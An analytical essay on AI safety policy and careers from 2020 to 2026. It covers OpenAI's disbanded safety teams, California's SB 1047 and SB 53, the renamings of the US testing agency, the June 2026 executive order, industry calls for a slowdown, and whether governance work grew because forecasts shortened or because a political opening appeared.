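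The companies were also influential before ChatGPT, and a policy boom that began in 2023 cannot have caused that earlier influence. Former OpenAI safety staff founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI published major papers on learning from human feedback in 2020 and early 2022, and by 2020 it had stopped releasing its best models for download.

Policy has since drawn researchers both out of AI companies and into them. The British institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and funded alignment research at universities, while the Seoul commitments gave companies another reason to employ testers. Nobody has measured the net effect. Better models are more likely to have caused both the turn to policy and the concentration of researchers in companies, because they alarmed governments and gave companies the revenue to hire and the systems that researchers most wanted to study. The turn to policy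 probably contributed a little by weakening a few independent employers, but most of the concentration would have happened anyway.

### What happens when a company changes its mind

A research team inside an AI company can use its findings almost immediately. Anthropic, for example, used its new method of reading a model's internal activity to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An outside group with the same idea would have had to persuade Anthropic to give it access.

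Company managers can close an alignment team quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Ten months later OpenAI dissolved the team, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into its wider research.

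Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff went to other AI companies, so their moves did not reduce the companies' share of alignment researchers. Leike now co-leads alignment science at Anthropic. John Schulman, a co-founder who had led alignment at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and then joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Lilian Weng, a safety lead at OpenAI, also joined Thinking Machines, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

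The Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in early 2026, is a much weaker example despite its name, because OpenAI may have lost little or no alignment research by closing it. OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, and it had seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) linked the team to making AI safe and trustworthy, and reported that OpenAI confirmed the team's members had moved to other roles. But Ftrain quotes the same TechCrunch article with different wording, which describes the team's job as explaining the mission to staff and the public.

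OpenAI's Preparedness team had a more direct safety role, testing models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI dissolved the team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated summary of news coverage. Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, adds that Dylan Scandinaro had led the team only since February. The testing seems to have continued, since OpenAI relied on it for decisions about Astra in the following weeks.

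Spreading safety staff across a company can put them closer to the people who build its products, but it also means outsiders can't tell how much safety work continues. A separate team has a leader who can resign publicly and a budget that outsiders can ask about, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

Companies also decide what to publish. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite reporting that the company may have held back research for competitive reasons. Gaps in the database may explain part of the fall, since Microsoft and three of the universities also published noticeably less.

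Safety research may suffer less from this secrecy than other work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimated safety's share of publications at the leading companies and found that OpenAI was doing better than its reputation suggested, and improving. Readers objected that the analysis had missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, and that companies keep most of their work on making language models more capable private, which makes safety look like a larger part of their research than it is. Competition has not stopped all cooperation. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the British institute jointly called for developers to preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning.

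Independent employers also close teams, as MIRI did. But a theorist who loses a job at a non-profit can usually continue the same work elsewhere, while an alignment researcher who leaves an AI company loses access to its private models and may have to leave unpublished results behind.

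## What happened to governance work when politics turned against AI safety?

Between September 2024 and June 2025, people working on AI governance lost a bill in California, a presidential order in Washington and a series of summits that had been friendly to their work. In the same period, two governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Most of the organisations and much of the testing survived. By late 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were backing a slowdown, while the American testing agency had no permanent director.

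### From Sacramento to Paris

California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt to address AI catastrophe in American law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer over a disaster such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

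Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, so it could miss a small, dangerous model. That is a fair criticism of using computing power to measure danger. But the same threshold exempted start-ups and universities, and a broader law would probably have drawn more opposition. The veto removed no existing protection, but it blocked duties that advocates wanted and that companies could not have revised on their own, unlike their safety frameworks.

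When President Trump repealed the Biden order on 20 January 2025, companies no longer had to report very large training runs or the results of their red-team tests. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make such reports routine but had not finished it. The Republican platform had promised the repeal the previous summer.

Voluntary testing continued after the order ended. Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kelly left in early February, while the institute's direction under Trump was still unclear.

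In February 2025, France hosted the AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and neither the US nor Britain signed the closing statement. Advocates lost a regular event where governments had pressed companies for commitments. The international review of evidence that governments had agreed to at Bletchley continued, and its first full report came out shortly before the French summit. India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in 2026.

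Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit. Ministers said it would focus on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This changed little for alignment researchers. The institute kept its staff and its access to models, and it launched the Alignment Project five months later. Legislation was the greater disappointment. The Labour Party had promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

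The American institute came closer to disappearing. In February 2025 the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, according to Lawfare, and Fortune wrote that the cuts might end the new institute. It survived, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the center would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI but would still test models for safety and vulnerabilities.

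### Why so many people opposed it

Companies and investors had more to lose as AI became a larger business. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that a state law might drive developers out of California. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

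Advocates of open models objected on different grounds. Early versions of SB 1047 seemed to make developers responsible for what strangers did with downloaded copies of their models, even though developers cannot switch off those copies or stop people from retraining them. Wiener later limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, and shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million on retraining a model. By then many programmers and academics had organised against the bill.

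Competition with China gave opponents an argument that appealed to both parties. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at much lower cost, and any rule that slowed American companies then looked likely to help China. The argument can also favour safety work, because a government that fears Chinese AI needs someone to test it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, which gave the agency a purpose its critics could support.

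Party loyalty mattered too. Biden's order put tests for biological weapons in the same document as rules on discrimination and civil rights, so Republicans who disliked one part could reject the whole. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Lutnick complained when he renamed the institute that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". By then, "AI safety" could mean either censorship or work unrelated to it, such as CAISI's tests for hacking ability.

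But the division was never purely partisan. Newsom is a Democrat, and so is Nancy Pelosi, who opposed SB 1047. The Republican congressman Jay Obernolte has led the effort to make CAISI permanent.

### Did advocates overstep?

In March 2025, Alexander Berger, whose organisation had funded much of the field's policy work, described an "explicit, well-organized, and vocal lobby" against AI safety regulation and admitted, "I didn't predict this degree of countermobilization". The Senate's 2023 AI forums had led to no meaningful legislation. Some opposition seemed easy to explain, because AI had become economically and strategically important and had not yet caused any large public harm.

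Berger also wondered whether advocates had made avoidable mistakes. The original version of the California bill seemed to have mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents. Berger thought the hostility of open-source advocates had also been damaging, and that the field might have prepared better for a more adversarial debate.

One advocate, who had run a small lobbying group in Washington, offered nearly the opposite diagnosis that year: the field had too few people doing politics. The advocate estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. Researchers had produced perhaps a dozen good policy ideas, but almost nobody was turning them into bills or persuading legislators to vote for them.

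Each account could explain a different part of the opposition. Drafting mistakes can explain why individual programmers or professors opposed SB 1047, but they don't explain well why opposition grew after advocates had lowered their demands. In 2025, California's legislators were working on a much milder bill when the administration proposed to stop states from regulating AI at all. This suggests that much of the conflict would have happened anyway, though a better first draft of SB 1047 might have left the field with fewer opponents.

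The two diagnoses also lead to different advice. If the first draft was the problem, a lobbying group needs people who can anticipate objections before a bill is public. If the field lacked political strength, it needed more supporters, and even a perfect draft would have failed without them. SB 1047 passed both houses of the legislature, so its advocates could win votes there but could not persuade a governor whom the industry was lobbying hard.

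### State laws and national security

Advocates had their clearest success in California, where Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill. After the veto, he asked a group of academics for recommendations, and Wiener used them in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic risks. It has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audits and no new liability for disasters. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that can raise billions.

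SB 53 mostly requires companies to do in public what many had already promised to do. That is still a gain, because a company that violates its published framework now breaks the law. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident.

States could pass these laws only because Congress had not stopped them. CIO Dive reported in June 2025 that the administration wanted a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws in its tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The administration then turned to the courts and to a new federal framework. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some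 state AI laws. The lawsuit does not concern catastrophic risk, but the draft shows that a future Congress could still undo state laws on frontier models.

In Washington, advocates talked more about national security. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, joined the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, in arguing that rival powers would sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance, and that this threat would deter such bids much as fear of retaliation restrains nuclear states. The Center, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, now also has a Frontier Security Institute, a name that puts catastrophic risk in terms defence officials already use.

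This language helped the field keep an audience but narrowed the subject. Officials who care about security want to know whether a model can break into a power station or help make a virus, and have less reason to ask whether it shares its developers' goals. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes such a change in federal policy, from making AI follow human values to protecting AI and everything connected to it from attack.

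### Elections, campaigns and the complaint about money

Both sides also began to spend heavily on elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want safeguards.

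Other campaigns appealed directly to the public. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a petition to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Presidents Obama and Biden. Having both of them as signatories made it harder to dismiss the cause as partisan.

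The former head of the Washington lobbying group thought that funders had given this kind of work far too little money. The group had received about $2 million, a fiftieth of what Leading the Future announced at its launch. The former head blamed the grantmakers' backgrounds. On the teams at five large funders, people with a research background outnumbered those with experience of political advocacy by about four to one, and no one on those teams seemed to have worked as a grantmaker outside effective altruism.

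The advocate's complaint was partly about how funders evaluated grants. Before joining the field, the advocate had run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties, where judges scored each application against published criteria, such as how many clients a programme had enrolled in health insurance. AI safety funders, by contrast, had never told the lobbying group how many meetings with officials, press mentions or changes to bills they expected for their money, so the group could neither aim for the right results nor refuse a grant too small to achieve them.

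Published criteria would make funders explain their decisions, but they suit homelessness services better than lobbying. A city can count the people it has housed, but counting a group's meetings in Congress doesn't show its influence, since 200 meetings may change nothing and one phone call could change a law. The advocate accepted that funders should sometimes overrule the scores. Even so, a group that knew it would earn points for meetings would hold more of them.

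The accusation of bias is harder to assess. The advocate who made it had an obvious interest in the answer, and a ratio of three researchers to one advocate does not show that the ratio should be different. US tax law also limits charities' spending on lobbying and bars them from supporting candidates, so a charitable foundation could not simply have matched Leading the Future. Still, the funders' caution put advocates at a disadvantage. Open Philanthropy had worried in 2020 that it did not know which regulations would help. By the time advocates had specific bills to defend, their opponents were much better prepared for a political fight.

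### A testing agency without a director

CAISI had three leaders in 2026 and lost the first two. In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Burns was out of the job within days. Burns had led a well-known OpenAI study of whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, which is the problem people would face with AI smarter than themselves.

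Accounts differ on how that happened. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. According to a Washington Post report recounted by MeriTalk, officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised the new director had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a legal battle with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

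In both accounts, Burns left because the department changed its mind. Only the Post gives a reason for the change. The quarrel with Anthropic makes that reason plausible, though it rests on the newspaper's own sources. If the Post is right, CAISI will find it harder to recruit. Few people outside the leading AI companies know how to test frontier models, and experts who join CAISI from those companies now have to worry about which companies the White House dislikes.

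The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor in the coming weeks. Arvind Raman, who had taken charge of NIST on 30 June, also became acting director.

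CAISI was still signing testing agreements with companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government test their models, bringing the number of companies with such agreements to at least five. Later that month the Commerce Department deleted the web page describing the new agreements and never explained why, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

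The public also learned less from the tests. In June administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI still published at least one assessment. In July it and its British counterpart released joint tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The next month Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to Lutnick to ask why CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan had directed it to study them (Khanna, 2026).

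In October the agency changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House also planned to bring in three of the agency's senior officials. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to help run the agency six months earlier. Also in October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy.

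By early November Raman was still acting director. CAISSI had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Critics of the move feared that officials would soften or withhold test results to please the industry. Others expected that being close to the president would bring the agency more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since an agency with influence in the White House may still be of little use to outsiders if it publishes nothing.

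CAISI has no power to make a company submit a model, and its tests seem to have found less than Britain's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, because much of its work concerns national security. But it has an eighth of the British institute's money and no settled leadership, so it probably found fewer.

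### The June order and its limits

Trump, who had repealed Biden's executive order on AI, signed his own on 2 June 2026. It was weaker than the draft he had been due to sign on 21 May. TechTarget reported that the draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before release, while the signed order gave it 30. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, wrote that Trump rejected the draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

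Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in its testing section authorises compulsory licensing.

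The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help make a biological weapon, or that deceived its developers, would not be covered unless it was also good at cyberattacks. The order gives NIST an advisory role and does not mention CAISI. It also relies on another weakened agency. CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, has lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center.

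Outsiders can't judge how strict the tests are, because the threshold is classified. Secrecy makes it harder for companies to train models to pass the tests, and hackers could learn from a published test which abilities to look for. But the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that government-funded research centres check the tests, since they have the necessary clearances and take no money from AI companies. The White House finished the rules for voluntary testing in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

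The ban on licensing was also weaker than it sounded. Within about two weeks, the administration's export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) called the controls in effect a licensing regime that could reach other companies. The controls depended on one cabinet member's discretion and affected a company already in conflict with the administration, whereas advocates of regulation had wanted rules companies could read in advance.

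### Companies ask for a slowdown

Pressure for stronger rules then came from inside the industry. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter called for the means to slow down together, including ways for each country to check that others were doing the same, but not for an immediate halt.

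In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law for frontier companies. It would require risk assessments and outside tests, place independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training runs. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

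These proposals go much further than SB 1047, which would not have let California veto a training run. The change is striking in companies such as OpenAI and Google, which had fought that bill two years earlier. But backing a slowdown in general is easier than supporting a particular law, and Amodei still opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was asking for rules that would burden smaller rivals more than itself.

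That accusation is partly fair, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford evaluators more easily than a start-up can. But a rule that applied only to the most capable models would spare most start-ups, and the waiting period would burden the leading companies most. A better test of sincerity is whether a company will accept a burden before the law requires it. Anthropic did so when it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November.

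In December the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of that time. Other companies did not stop, and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, so most progress presumably went on as before.

If the same ratio held for longer delays, a one-year delay by Anthropic alone would gain the world 17 to 26 days. The ratio might improve if Anthropic were further ahead or if its example persuaded others to wait. Persuading others is probably the more valuable effect, and a forecast of one company's training schedule may not capture it. The estimate is still a strong argument for treaties and laws over voluntary restraint, because competition would offset much less of a delay that applied to every leading company at once.

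### Which gains were durable?

Policy gains last longer when more people have to agree to undo them. Trump could end Biden's reporting requirement by signing an order, but overriding the state laws on frontier models would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

| Gain | What it rests on | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal duty to report large training runs | One president's order | Lasted less than 15 months |
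| US testing agency | A Commerce Department decision and yearly funding | On its third name, with an acting director |
| US tests before release | Agreements with companies | At least five companies have signed, but any could withdraw |
| Export controls on frontier models | Existing law, used at the Commerce Secretary's discretion | Imposed on Anthropic in June and later eased |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government budget | Survived a change of governing party and of name |
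| California and New York laws on frontier models | State legislation | California's in force, New York's due in January 2027 |
| EU duties for the most capable models | EU legislation | In force since August 2025 |

The British institute is the exception, since it has lasted without a law of its own. The Conservatives founded it and Labour kept it, perhaps because neither party treated it as a symbol of the other. It had also become useful to the rest of the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so a minister who closed it would have to find that expertise elsewhere.

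In June 2026 the House science committee advanced Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI, the American agency, in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, a president would need Congress's help to abolish the agency but could still leave it without a director. Officials could also continue to keep its findings private unless the law required the agency to publish them.

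## Did the shift follow shorter timelines or a political opening?

Some people may have moved into governance work because they expected dangerous AI to arrive before alignment research was ready for it, and others because governments had started to listen and hire. Most of the people doing this work stayed in it after the US government turned against AI safety in early 2025, which is a clue to why they had moved.

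### What each explanation predicts

Both explanations can be true of the same person, but they make different predictions:

| | If shorter timelines drove the shift | If a political opening drove it |
|---|---|---|
| When people move | After forecasts shorten | After public attention rises and jobs appear |
| Who moves first | Those who expect dangerous AI soonest | Those with political skills or contacts, whatever their timelines |
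| What happens when politics turns hostile | They stay, because AI is no further away | Some leave and fewer newcomers arrive |

Shorter timelines explain the shift to policy only if people also thought governments could act faster than researchers could solve alignment. Expecting AI soon can also favour technical research. When a well-known AGI forecast moved six years earlier in April 2022, Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, concluded that people should speed up alignment work.

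### Kingdon's policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of political openings in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces it to the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which problems, solutions and decision makers exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon described three streams. The problem stream consists of the issues officials have come to think need action, often after a striking event. The policy stream consists of the ideas specialists have worked out. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government and the national mood.

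A policy window is a short period in which advocates can join the three streams. According to a summary of Kingdon's book in the Commons Library, a window can close because the problem seems fixed, a crisis passes, an important official leaves or no single proposal wins out. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention moves on faster than officials can design a solution, so advocates need one ready. Kingdon wrote that successful advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*).

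In 2023 ChatGPT and the extinction statement got AI risk recognised as a problem, and British ministers who wanted to host a summit provided much of the political support. Policy proposals were less developed than either. In a career guide written that year, 80,000 Hours said that few concrete public proposals were ready for governments to adopt, and that it knew of few job openings in advocacy or outside auditing. Model testing was further along than most ideas because ARC Evals had already tried it with OpenAI and Anthropic. That may be partly why governments ended 2023 with testing institutes and voluntary commitments instead of licences.

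Kingdon was explaining why governments adopt policies, and applying his idea to why researchers change jobs can stretch it too far. CSET opened in 2019, when few politicians cared about advanced AI, but a defender of the opportunity explanation can say that CSET's funder was preparing for a window that had not opened yet. If moves made before a window opens count as preparation and later ones count as a response, no date could prove the explanation wrong. Its prediction about what happens after a window closes is the most open to disproof.

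In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy pointed out that it funded the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, and said other grantees had contributed to the UK summit and the US executive order. A funder has reasons to overstate its own influence. But if even part of this is right, the political opening that contributed to later governance work was itself partly a result of earlier governance work.

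### Which came first?

Ajeya Cotra's AI timelines were among the most influential in the field, and they shortened before ChatGPT's release. In early August 2022, Cotra moved the median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

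The 2036 figure had been 15% two years earlier, so the rise to 35% roughly tripled the odds, from about 0.18 to 0.54. The most important reason was that Cotra had come to think AI would not need to automate all of science to transform the world, because automating most AI research would speed up everything else.

Cotra's timelines had shortened by ten years, but she was unsure how much this should change anyone's decisions. She expected to be more forceful when recruiting people to work on AI safety or policy. The main strategic question the change raised for her was whether fairly limited AI systems could make rapid progress on alignment shortly before dangerous ones arrived. Three months later she moved further into technical work, taking charge of Open Philanthropy's technical grants.

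Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who signs up, show the order of events in more detail. The site has two questions about AGI. The easier one requires a single system that can do tasks such as solving the maths section of an American college entrance exam and exploring every room of a difficult video game. The harder one also requires robotic skills, such as assembling a car from instructions, and the ability to answer questions for two hours without being exposed as a machine, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

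In spring 2022, the forecast on the easier question fell from the 2040s to 2033 in about a week. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) reported the drop, which followed the release of an image generator (DALL-E 2), a language model (PaLM) and a paper on training models more efficiently. By 31 October the forecast had fallen to 2028, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023). New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) reported on 9 December that ChatGPT had barely "moved the needle".

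The harder question changed later. A reply to *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022) gives its median as 2045 on 20 April 2022. By 24 March 2023 it was only about ten years away, according to Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. Here are both beside the governance work of the time, with grant totals from the dataset of AI safety history:

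| Date of forecast | Easier question | Harder question | Governance work |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | | $1.5m of grants in 2020 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | $3.6m of grants in 2021 |
| 20 April 2022 | 2032 | 2045 | $10.3m of grants in 2022 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | |
| 9 December 2022 | 2027 | | ChatGPT is nine days old |
| 24 March 2023 | 2025 | about 2033 | The pause letter is two days old |
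| 2023, after GPT-4 | 2026 | 2031 | UK taskforce and Bletchley summit, $18.4m of grants in 2023 |
| December 2024 | | 2031 | 80,000 Hours has ranked governance first since August |

Between October 2021 and 2023, the forecast date for the easier question moved 21 years closer, and 19 years of that shift happened before ChatGPT's release. The date for the harder question moved 14 years closer, with only 5 years of the shift before the release. The Decoder gives a much later starting forecast for the harder question, 2057, which would make the shift 26 years, 17 of them before ChatGPT. With either starting forecast, timelines had shortened a good deal before politicians took much interest.

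Governance grants did not follow these forecasts closely. They more than doubled in 2021, although the forecast date for the easier question had moved 15 years later since August 2020. They nearly tripled in 2022, when that date moved much closer. Funders plan grants months ahead and had their own views on AI, so Metaculus is only a rough guide to what they believed. Even so, the 2021 increase is hard to explain if funding follows timelines.

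Some of the change in the Metaculus median may also have come from new forecasters. A commenter on Leong's 2022 post noticed that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. If the newcomers expected AI sooner than everyone else, the median would have fallen even if nobody had changed their forecast.

The best evidence for the timelines explanation is a post from 5 November 2022, 25 days before ChatGPT's release. In *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, Akash (2022) and two colleagues recommended that 40–60% of alignment researchers work on gaining time, up from an estimated 20%. They assumed that AGI would probably arrive within 5 to 15 years and that current approaches to alignment seemed unlikely to work. They made nearly the whole case for leaving alignment research before there was much of a political opening.

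But the post hardly mentioned governments. It recommended that researchers explain the danger to AI companies, build tests that might persuade a company to stop, and demonstrate theoretical risks in real systems. Its authors admitted they had thought even less about government than about other parts of governance. One commenter complained that people dismissed governments as hopeless without learning how they worked. Short timelines had already given some researchers a reason to slow AI down, but they planned to do it through the companies.

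Linchuan Zhang, the fund manager, objected to switching from alignment research to slowing AI. If there were about 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people making AI more capable, one more researcher would speed alignment up by 1/300, while cancelling out one developer's work would slow AI by only 1/30,000. By these rough figures, someone would have to be 100 times better at slowing AI than at research for the switch to make sense. But a law applies to all 30,000 people at once, so a realistic chance of passing one changes the calculation far more than taking a few years off a forecast does.

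After November 2022 the two explanations are very hard to separate, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 affected both forecasts and politics. Surveys of machine learning researchers have the same problem. Epoch AI lists a median of 2059 for human-level AI in the survey that AI Impacts ran in 2022, before ChatGPT. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers answered nearly the same questions, and the median was 2047. They answered in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release and just before the Bletchley summit. Most of the respondents also worked outside the AI safety field, so their answers are weak evidence about the people who moved from technical research to governance.

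The period after 2023 fits a political opening somewhat better than shorter timelines. The forecast on the harder Metaculus question was 2031 in both 2023 and December 2024, while employers' demand for policy skills stayed high and 80,000 Hours changed its ranking. But changing careers takes time, so some of the shift could have been a late reaction to the forecasts of 2022.

### The reasons people gave

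MIRI attributed its own change both to less hope that technical solutions would arrive in time and to a more receptive public. Its leaders had been pessimistic for years, so their pessimism better explains why they were ready to move than why they moved in 2023. The public reaction was new, but so was GPT-4, so MIRI's case does not clearly favor the political explanation.

80,000 Hours gave a longer list in August 2024, when it put governance above technical research in its career rankings. Sorting its nine reasons takes some judgement:

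| Reason | Type |
|---|---|
| Experts are increasingly excited about technical AI governance | Other (expert opinion) |
| People with technical track records are choosing governance | Other (what colleagues do) |
| Governance jobs inside AI companies can shape the technology | Opportunity |
| There are many more jobs, and governments are readier to act | Opportunity |
| Governance is less developed than technical research | Neglect |
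| Industry is pushing back, so policy may need more advocates | Neglect |
| Governance also covers misuse, stable totalitarianism and the suffering of digital minds | Other (new risks) |
| AI is accelerating, and safety research may need more time | Timelines |
| Even a technical breakthrough would need rules to ensure that companies use it | Other (technical work needs policy) |

Only one of the nine reasons is mainly about timelines. Two are about opportunity, or four on a generous count that includes the excitement about technical AI governance and the last reason, which concerns something 80,000 Hours thought had become more feasible. The reasons are unweighted, so one could have mattered more than the other eight together.

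80,000 Hours took industry pushback as a sign that policy work needed more people. This conflicts with the simple opportunity explanation, because if people move into policy when it is easy, organised opposition should put them off.

Stated reasons are also a poor guide to motives. People who announce a career change tend to give the reasons that sound best, so someone who moved because their research was going badly and the government was hiring may instead cite the risk that AI will soon kill everyone. An organisation that depends on donations has to explain a change of plan in terms its donors will accept. 80,000 Hours is not an independent source on the field's reasoning, because its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which also paid for much of the governance work that 80,000 Hours recommended.

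Beliefs about timelines can also follow from career choices, as Cotra worried in the 2022 update. Most of her social circle believed in short timelines, and she suspected that this belief emotionally justified many people's decision to devote their careers to AI risk. She often heard that her forecasts were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although almost everyone outside that circle would have called them too short.

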